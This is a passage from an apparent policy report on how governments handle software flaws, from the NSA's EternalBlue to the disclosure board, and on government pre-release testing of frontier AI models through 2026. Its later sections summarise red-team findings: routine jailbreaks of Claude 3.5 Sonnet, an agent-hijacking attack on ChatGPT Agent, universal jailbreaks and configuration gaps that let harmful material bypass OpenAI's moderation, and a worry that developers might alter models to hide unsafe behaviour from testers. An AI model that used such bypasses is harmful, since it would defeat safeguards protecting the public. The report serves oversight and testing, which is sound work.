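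These are sensible questions, but some are very hard to answer. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk of many flaws in its own products. It may know which customers bought a program but not which makers of medical devices or bank machines have built the same code into their products. Officials deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw cannot consult that company, so they will usually know less than it does.

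### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, for five years. A former official called the intelligence it produced "unreal", according to International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, which drew on reporting by The Washington Post. Another former employee said the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable if a target had discovered the tool and turned it on the United States.

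The NSA then lost control of EternalBlue. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The first batch exploited previously unknown flaws in networking equipment from Cisco and Fortinet. According to a Reuters report described by EFF, investigators believed someone had accidentally left those tools on a computer outside the NSA's network, and the agency learned of the exposure at or near the time. It is unclear whether EternalBlue leaked the same way.

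The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, but not the public, about the theft. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. On April 14, the Shadow Brokers published close to 300 megabytes of files, including tools for attacking many versions of Windows (Snopes, 2017). On May 12, criminals used the stolen exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. It reached at least 150 countries (Fortune, 2017).

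Many customers had not installed the patch, which had been available for 59 days. *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, by Microsoft's president Brad Smith, accepts that the company has the first responsibility for its products and says customers must keep their systems updated. It also blames governments for stockpiling flaws, and compares the theft to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen.

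Earlier disclosure would probably have reduced the damage. If the NSA had told Microsoft when it began using the flaw, customers would have had years to update instead of two months. Some of the machines at risk in 2017 ran old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported but may still have been updating routinely when the NSA first used the tool. However, the NSA would have given up five years of intelligence whose value outsiders can't measure. It is also unclear whether the interagency board ever voted on EternalBlue, because five years of use would put its beginning around 2012, when by Daniel's account the NSA was still reviewing flaws alone.

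The case also shows a gap in Daniel's nine questions. They cover the chance that someone else will discover the flaw, but not the chance that someone will steal it from the government, which was the risk that mattered with EternalBlue. An AI developer that gives a security agency a model without safeguards, or detailed reports of working jailbreaks, has to trust the agency not to lose them.

### What the published numbers leave out

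In October 2015 the NSA responded to suspicion that it hoarded software flaws. It said in *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015) that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of them. The full wording, which EFF quoted, applies that figure only to flaws that had gone through the NSA's internal review and were in products "made and used in the United States". The other 9 percent were flaws that vendors had already fixed or that the NSA had kept for national security reasons, according to Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015).

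The percentage also does not show when flaws were disclosed. In a Reuters story carried by The Japan Times (2015), current and former officials said the NSA often used a flaw in its own attacks before disclosing it. EternalBlue would presumably count as disclosed, even though Microsoft reportedly heard about it only after it was stolen. The percentage also gives every flaw equal weight, although an agency could disclose nine minor bugs and withhold one that gives access to every Windows computer.

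Estimates of how many flaws the government holds are rough. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, concluded from interviews, public documents and budget figures that the NSA probably kept only dozens. Most of his audience had guessed hundreds or more. The security expert Bruce Schneier told The Christian Science Monitor (*How Washington evaluates software vulnerabilities*) that outsiders who claim to know the number are wrong to say so.

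The first official count of disclosed flaws came out in early 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden published a one-page document he had received as the Biden administration was ending. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had voted in earlier years to keep secret.

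We can't calculate a disclosure rate from the 39 disclosed flaws, because the document doesn't give the number that the board reviewed or kept. If the board disclosed 91 percent of new submissions in 2023, matching the NSA's older figure, it reviewed about 32 of them (29 ÷ 0.91) and kept about 3. It also released 10 flaws that it had kept before, and it couldn't continue releasing 10 a year while adding only 3. So either 2023 was an unusual year or the board normally keeps a larger share than the NSA's figure suggests. The comparison is loose, since the NSA was describing only its own flaws and an earlier period.

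The document also omits how long the government had held those 10 flaws and why it changed its mind. If officials disclosed them because criminals had started using them, saying so would have given the public some evidence of how often other people find the same flaws. A 2017 RAND study of one set of flaws, which Zetter cites, found that they generally lasted seven years or more before the software's maker learned of them or accidentally removed them.

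### What Congress requires

A law passed in December 2019 obliges the Director of National Intelligence to report on the process every year. Section 3316a of title 50 of the US Code requires a classified report to the congressional intelligence committees with three figures for the previous year:

- how many flaws agencies submitted for review
- how many the government disclosed to the maker or the public
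- how many agencies excluded from review, by category

An unclassified appendix must state how many flaws the government disclosed and how many of those it knows have been patched. In 2022, Congress required the government to publish the appendix. The law does not require the government to tell the public how many flaws it kept secret.

The published appendix does not fully meet even this requirement. It gives the number of patched flaws as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. Yet the 2010 policy required agencies to report on what they disclosed, including who received the information and what fixes or other protections followed. Zetter also notes that the government should have produced appendices going back to 2018, but only the one for 2023 had appeared when she wrote.

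The committees see more than the public does, but Wyden, who sits on the Senate committee, doubts that they see enough. His office said the public doesn't know how many decisions were unanimous, how many resulted from an appeal, or how often agencies that hack outvoted agencies that defend.

### Exemptions, votes and legal force

Some flaws never reach the board because agencies can withhold those they buy under a nondisclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a similar understanding. Sellers ask for nondisclosure agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers flaws that several buyers may already be using. An agency can also buy access to a device without buying the flaw, as when the FBI hired a security firm in March 2016 to break into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. A firm that sells only access may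 never explain its method well enough for anyone to review it.

The practical argument for the exemption is that sellers and allies would stop sharing flaws if the government might publish them. Agencies must still report excluded flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded, and the committees get totals by category. A separate law, the US Code's *Annual reports on certain cyber vulnerabilities procured by intelligence community*, requires the CIA and NSA directors to report to the committees on flaws bought from foreign companies. That requirement runs only through 2026.

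Schneier (2015), in *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, complained that the NSA "plays fast and loose" with deciding which flaws enter the process. He asked whether it had submitted flaws that it knew Hacking Team, a seller of surveillance software, was exploiting. The 2010 policy gave him some grounds for suspicion, because the agency that finds a flaw applies the entry test itself, and flaws found before the policy took effect did not have to go through the process.

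Critics also object that only government agencies vote on the board, and that several of them want flaws for their own operations. The government can reply that other members favor disclosure. In a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, a former official said that Homeland Security was often the most vigorous "dove", arguing for disclosure before someone else found the flaw. But an official quoted in the same story said that the share of serious flaws disclosed had not changed much after the White House took over. That could mean the NSA had been making reasonable decisions on its own, or that the extra participants had little influence.

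Rob Joyce, the White House official who published the 2017 charter, argued that the government needs to keep some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (post quoted by the National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). His argument counters the demand that governments disclose everything, which is close to what Microsoft wanted, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody independent checks how the board makes its choices.

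The law requires the reports to Congress, but the rest of the process is only policy. A president can rewrite it, and an intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit only has to tell the committees within 30 days. Healey told Zetter that an administration could easily reverse the default and keep flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them. Agencies can also neglect the policy without anyone changing it, as they did from 2010 to 2013.

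The process gives instructions only to agencies, so a company that learns of a flaw this way doesn't have to fix it. The retired NSA official recalled having to persuade companies that a problem existed. A disclosure counts as sharing information (effect grade 1) and becomes a technical fix (grade 2) only if the company writes one. A company also can't demand disclosure, because it doesn't know which flaws the government is holding.

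### The six questions applied to software flaws

Unlike the June 2026 order on AI models, the process has a public general standard, short deadlines, and a board on which the NSA has one vote alongside other agencies. The NSA has the same two missions, spying and defense, in both cases, but under the order its director decides which models are covered and only has to consult others first.

| Question | Answer for software flaws |
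|---|---|
| Who decides? | A board of government agencies, by majority vote if it can't reach consensus |
| Under what published authority and standard? | A public charter that favors disclosure; it is White House policy, not law |
| By what deadline? | One business day to notify agencies, five days for them to respond, seven business days to disclose; yearly review of flaws the board keeps |
| With what recorded reasons? | The 2010 policy required a record of each decision, but reasons were not on its list of what to record |
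| Who can review the decision? | An agency on the board can appeal; the software maker doesn't know there is anything to appeal |
| What do officials report publicly? | By law, yearly totals of flaws disclosed and known to be patched; the 2023 edition omits the second |

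## Promises, agreements and joint tests, 2023 to 2025

Government testing of unreleased AI models began with a voluntary promise, as the NSA's review of cryptography papers had. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and persuaded them to let officials test new models before release. More companies made promises over the next year, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to do the testing. The only compulsory element, a duty to report to the US government, lasted less than 15 months. The clearest cases in which government testers found a flaw and the developer then fixed it are from 2025.

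### Britain's request for model weights

Sunak announced the deal in June 2023, saying the companies would give Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials had negotiated this wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details. Access might have meant a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) to study on secure government computers, or a link to a model on the company's own computers, where its staff could watch the tests.

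The government asked the companies for their model weights, but they refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments, democratic or not, might then want the same. Officials soon realized they could run their planned tests through a chat window, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They also decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them, since the whole program depended on the companies' cooperation.

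Britain still wanted an assurance that company staff would not watch. Some researchers feared that a developer that knew the tests could alter a model to hide unsafe behavior. Under a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. Testers would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the British institute, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. That is plausible for laboratory skills, but the method can't show whether a model has learned a particular secret. The promise not to log was also hard to verify, because the tests ran on the companies' machines.

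### Eight commitments to the White House

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make a model misbehave ("internal and external red-teaming"), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks. The outside testers were to include independent experts but did not have to include government officials. The companies also promised to work toward "information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

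None of the companies promised to let a government test a model before release. The commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4, then the best available from OpenAI.

The companies also kept full control over what to do with the results. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the commitments did not link red-teaming to the decision to release a model. A company did not have to brief its senior managers on the results before they approved a launch. Outside experts might test an early version, which the company could then train further before release.

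Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both by signing agreements with the US institute in 2024.

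The low score for the other 14 companies may understate what they did, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed themselves and excluded leaks and press reports. Google had let the British institute test its Gemini Ultra model before launch, but this became public only in January 2025, when three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME. Google's zero therefore reflects its lack of disclosure and does not show that it refused to cooperate. The White House had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments, so the public had no better record.

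### The reporting duty and its end

President Biden added a compulsory element on October 30, 2023, with *Executive Order 14110*. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defense. Hegseth threatened to use the same law against Anthropic in 2026.

The order told the commerce secretary to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Roughly, this meant a general-purpose model powerful enough to pose a serious security risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, companies had to keep the government informed about:

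- their training plans, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests

The binding duty required companies to tell the government what their own testers had found, but not to let officials run tests or to delay or change a model after an alarming result. By itself, the duty could produce nothing beyond effect grade 1, information shared. It is difficult for outsiders to confirm even that the information was shared, because the reports went to the government and not to the public.

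President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. CIO Dive reported that he considered the reporting requirement overly burdensome and bad for innovation. Jason Healey feared that the policy on software flaws could be reversed just as easily, since one president can cancel what another has ordered. The reversal ended the reporting requirement, the only part of these arrangements that the government could have enforced, but it did not affect the voluntary commitments of 2023, which the companies had said they would keep until regulations on the same issues came into force.

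### What companies agreed to at Bletchley

Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration about AI's risks. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union and nine companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.

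The UK government announced that the group had agreed a "plan" for testing models before and after deployment, with a role for governments. The official record of the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is worded much more cautiously. In it, those present "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together on tests, and acknowledged that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The closest the companies came to a promise was a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice collaboratively. The record doesn't commit any company to handing over a model, set a date, or specify what happens if a test goes badly.

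The wording was also awkward for Britain. Governments recognized a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries", but most of the leading developers were American. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The statement preserved the responsibilities of countries where a model is only used, but gave them no right to test it.

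British officials described the outcome in firmer terms. Three months later, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that nine leading companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Ian Hogarth chaired the institute, which Sunak had formally launched at the summit, and he had an obvious interest in reading the agreement generously. By May 2024 the trade press was describing a narrower agreement, under which four major developers would open their systems to testing before release. Some companies may have agreed to more in private than in the published statement. But the statement itself never required them to submit models for testing, and a developer that later withheld one could point this out.

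### The missing access of 2024

According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of those four developers had not yet given the institute the access they had agreed to. The institute's own accounts were more positive. Hogarth had written in February that testing before deployment was under way on models from leading companies. In May, the institute's *Fourth progress report* said that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and described "real engagement" from the companies on further tests.

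Both accounts could be true if one developer had provided a model and the others were still negotiating. The model was probably Gemini Ultra. By January 2025 the institute was known to have tested three models before launch, and the other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, came out after the Politico report.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not access unreleased models. Testing models before release was supposed to be a major focus of the institute's work, according to the committee's press release, carried by Wired-Gov. "If true, this would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission", the committee wrote, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly. It asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release.

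The government still declined to give such a list in January 2026. An MP noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Those sensitivities are a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or the name of an unannounced product, but a weaker one here, because the question asked only whether models already on the market had been tested.

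The institute's access to models improved during 2024. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it on their most advanced models. At least three of the 16 were tested before launch. Because the institute regularly tested models that were already public, the total is weak evidence of how often developers gave it access before launch.

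### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the resulting promises to May 21. Sixteen companies initially committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, and more had joined by February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, the document sets out three outcomes for companies to achieve.

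Governments at the summit agreed that models should not have certain capabilities, such as the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons or to evade human oversight, without appropriate safeguards. They did not say what level of capability would be too high. Six months later, Ilott and Leung described specific thresholds as still being worked out with industry and academics.

In the meantime, companies used their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) described how the company was meeting its summit commitments. Under its framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards were in place. It could release a model that scored "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one that scored "high" or lower. An internal group advised OpenAI's leaders on these scores, and a committee of the company's board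 could delay a release.

These are real constraints if the company follows them. But OpenAI chose the thresholds, did the scoring and was already revising the framework. It had first published the framework in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the summit can't have prompted it. Tests by the British or American government could inform OpenAI's score, but a bad result did not automatically stop a release. Asked in May 2024 whether voluntary promises were enough, the British technology department told Computer Weekly that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

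### The US institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says these set up a framework for the institute to access major new models "prior to and following their public release". They also provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

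That was a clearer promise of early access than anything in the White House or Bletchley texts. The memoranda were not legally binding, however, as Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reported. The public announcement summarized them in a few sentences and left out most of what an outsider would need to judge them:

- how long before a release the institute would get a model
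- who would decide that a model was "major"
- whether the testers would get versions without safeguards
- whether a company could stop the institute from publishing a result
- what would happen if a company rejected the institute's advice

Three days and two months of testing would both count as access before release, but they allow very different work. In three days a tester can run a set of prepared questions, while two months is long enough to build new attacks and try them again after the developer has responded.

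The US institute was also small, with a budget that TIME put at around a tenth of its British partner's. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden gave it the added tasks of testing new frontier models and working with the NSA on classified evaluations. Its memoranda with the two companies remained the basis for testing until the parties renegotiated them, as CAISI announced in May 2026.

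### Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes' test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first to show what the new access could produce. Engineers, scientists and subject specialists from both institutes tested the model for a limited period before its release on October 22, 2024, less than two months after the American agreement, and shared their findings with Anthropic. Longterm Wiki holds a copy of the institutes' summary.

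Ilott and Leung describe the methods the British institute used at the time. Automated tests of hundreds of questions gave a quick measure of a model's knowledge. Specialists in a particular threat then questioned the model in depth about realistic scenarios. In "human uplift" studies, people such as novices or computer science students attempted a potentially harmful task with the help of an AI model, and researchers measured whether it improved their results. The uplift studies came closest to measuring the danger, since a model can score well on automated tests and still be of little use to a novice.

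In joint tests, the institutes found that Claude was better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. Testers could also "routinely" get around its safeguards by jailbreaking it, TIME reported. The safeguards seem to have needed repair, but that might have been difficult in the time available. A few months earlier, the British institute had found that even basic jailbreaks worked on the public models it tested, so Claude's weakness was typical of the period.

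The detailed technical report is dated November 19, so customers had been using the model for four weeks before they could read the full findings. Anthropic did not have to wait for publication to learn the findings and could have acted on them at any time. But nobody outside could use the published report to ask, before the launch, why the company was going ahead.

The institutes next tested OpenAI's o1. OpenAI confirmed that both institutes had evaluated the capabilities of o1 and an earlier version, o1-preview. The evaluations of OpenAI's models under the American agreement covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, among others. The institutes published their account of the o1 test in December 2024, the month OpenAI released the model. OpenAI did not specify in its update whether the institutes evaluated o1-preview before its release.

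Neither test led to a publicly known change in the model. According to TIME, the British institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property. Outsiders rarely hear about tests that find nothing new, but part of the Gemini Ultra result leaked. Two anonymous sources told TIME that the test had found no significant risks that were not already known.

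### New names and a change of emphasis

On February 14, 2025, the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Fortune (2025) reported that Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, called the institute's changes "the logical next step in how we approach responsible AI development". That same week, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In June the US institute also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

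After the two bodies were renamed, both kept testing with OpenAI and Anthropic, and they examined the companies' systems more deeply in 2025 than in 2024. The narrower emphasis on security may have helped, because developers can act at once on the exploitable flaws that testers find, and looking for such flaws suits a government more interested in national security than in bias or social harm.

### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

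CAISI's work in July 2025 produced an attack on ChatGPT Agent that succeeded about half the time. Its experts had found two software flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections in OpenAI's design. The flaws became dangerous when combined with agent hijacking, in which an attacker corrupts the information an agent uses to decide what to do. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws.

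OpenAI fixed the flaws within a day, which suggests that fixing them was much easier than recognizing that they mattered. Accounts differ on who underestimated them: OpenAI writes that CAISI initially thought the flaws were unexploitable, while CyberScoop attributes that belief to OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI took part in the work, so its account is more direct, but it is also more flattering to the company. The difference affects how much credit CAISI deserves, because if OpenAI's own engineers had dismissed the flaws, the company would probably have left them in place without outside help.

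The British work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted longer, from May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, both manually and with automated searches. OpenAI then used the jailbreaks they found against its monitoring systems to improve those systems and measure the improvement.

Some of the testers' most useful findings were configuration errors that had little to do with the model. These errors let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A better-trained monitor would not have helped, because the material never reached it. OpenAI changed the product's configuration in response. It dealt with other reports by changing how it enforced its policies or by further training its classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous content.

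By the end, testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many moderation flags. An ordinary user who did that would probably have lost their account before succeeding. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before, but it gives no before-and-after success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

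Later accounts made the fixes sound more complete than OpenAI had. CEPA, a policy institute, wrote in 2026 that the British testers had found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped people make biological weapons, and that OpenAI had fixed them all before the launch. OpenAI claimed only that it had assessed more than a dozen reports and that "some" had led to each type of fix. It also described the work as a continuing collaboration, not tied to any one launch.

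Researchers outside government also found problems. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers from OpenAI's network of outside experts, all with relevant doctorates, made 110 attempts to break ChatGPT Agent's safeguards, and 16 of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The outlet also reports that OpenAI used the findings to write fixes before launch. These researchers might have found some of the same weaknesses as UK AISI, but UK AISI's deeper access made its search more efficient.

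The 2025 work also included the attack on Anthropic's filters that led the company to restructure them. The table grades these cases by their publicly known effects. No government could have enforced any of the outcomes.

| Case | Effect grade | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's test of Gemini Ultra | 0, nothing known | Before release; only anonymous sources have described the result |
| Joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1, information shared | Test before release; technical report four weeks after |
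| Joint test of OpenAI's o1 | 1, information shared | Test before release; public account in the month of release |
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent | 2, technical fix | Attack and fix both after release |
| UK AISI's attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards | 2, technical fix | Before and after two launches; OpenAI does not date each fix |
| Both institutes' attacks on Anthropic's filters | 2, technical fix | Before and after deployment; Anthropic does not date each finding |

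### How testing has changed since

Developers have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and results from 2024 are almost no help in judging the models of late 2026. The tests have changed too. In 2026 the AI Security Institute was measuring how long a hacking task a model could complete on its own. In a narrow set of cyber tests, it found that this length was doubling every few months and that the pace of doubling had increased. More companies also take part, including Microsoft, which joined the British program in May 2026. Even so, the institute had by then found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, The Star reported.

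## Claude Mythos and the executive order, April to June 2026

By early 2026 the US government could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed, and the Trump administration had cancelled the only reporting requirement. The administration's attitude changed in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Eight weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA the leading role in judging such models. By then the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for its own work.

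### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that over the previous few weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos found nearly all the flaws without human guidance. It also wrote many working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

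Some experts suspected that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was a marketing ploy. But the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel patched the flaws that Anthropic described, so at least those were real. UK AISI also tested the model and called it a "step up" from earlier ones, though it claimed only that Mythos could exploit systems with weak security. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and frequent critic of Anthropic, considered the warning "more on the real side".

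Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of launching Mythos publicly. The project gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase and to more than 40 other organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that other companies would have comparable systems within months, and that freely downloadable Chinese ones would exist within a year and a half.

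Because of that forecast, officials could not easily leave the problem to one careful company. The danger also extended to banks and power plants, which the government already had a duty to help protect. Vice President JD Vance, who had championed deregulation of AI, became increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

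### Which officials knew, and when

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos on February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum to Amodei, and told outsiders later. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) cites an Anthropic official who said the company had briefed "senior officials across the U.S. government" on Mythos's offensive and defensive capabilities before any external release. The talks included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends federal networks and helps companies protect critical infrastructure. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) cites a source close to the matter who gave a similar account.

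Neither account gives a date for the briefings, but by April 7 many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks. If the Anthropic official was right that the briefings came before any outsider had the model, they probably took place by mid-March, around the time the Pentagon was formally excluding Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

The later contacts are easier to date. About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned Amodei, Altman and other chief executives about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according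 to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Ten days later, Amodei met Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles to discuss the government's use of Mythos and Anthropic's security practices.

Not every agency that knew about the model could use it. The NSA was using Mythos by April 19, two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools were a danger. CISA still had no access on April 21, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported in June that CISA had received the model about a week earlier, but without clear parameters from ONCD for using it. CISA, which is responsible for helping American companies defend themselves, therefore got Mythos more than a month after the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks.

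### Whose decision the restriction was

The best evidence is that Anthropic itself chose to hold Mythos back. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it "decided to release the model to a small number of partners" because of the hacking abilities its own tests had found, and that its safety policy had not required this. Government organizations were among the outside testers, and Anthropic included their results in its risk assessment, so officials may have influenced the decision. But the published accounts of the briefings describe Anthropic informing the government and do not describe officials asking for limits. On that evidence, the briefings rate effect grade 1, information shared.

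The government had more influence over Anthropic's next step. In late April, Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to roughly 70 more organizations, but administration officials told the company they disagreed, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The officials had some reason to worry about security, because a small group of unauthorized users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. They also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

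Anthropic added about 150 organizations on June 2, nearly five weeks after the objection became public. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it credited "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry, software maintainers and the US government. If the objection caused the wait, this second consultation reached grade 3, release delayed or narrowed, but Anthropic may also have needed the time to check the new organizations' security. The new group was more than twice the size of the one officials had opposed, so officials at most delayed access. Hospitals and water companies that might have been fixing flaws in May had to wait until June. Press reports mentioned no law that would have let the White House stop the expansion.

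### CAISI's agreements of May 5

While the White House considered how to respond to Mythos, CAISI extended its voluntary testing program. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for such testing.

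CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that both partnerships continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The announcement did not describe the changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had accepted earlier access, longer tests or new limits on publication.

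In the same announcement, CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total appears to combine tests done before and after release, and the announcement gives no separate figure for either. It shows that CAISI had become an active tester, but not how often it tested a model early enough to affect the launch.

By May 11 the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, and the old link later led to CAISI's home page, according to Rozen. The removal did not itself change the companies' agreements, but it was an early sign that CAISI's position was less secure than the announcement had suggested.

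### The cancelled signing

A White House working group was considering a formal review process, possibly modeled on Britain's, according to a report quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By the third week of May, officials had drafted an executive order. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, it would have set up a voluntary scheme in which the government could study a new model for 90 days before its public release. The NSA would have run classified evaluations, and the Treasury would have organized information sharing between AI companies and the people defending banks and hospitals.

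A former official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that security agencies used to need "a lot of hand holding" from the companies during tests, but now felt ready to examine models themselves.

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on May 21. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and worried that it could hurt American companies competing with China.

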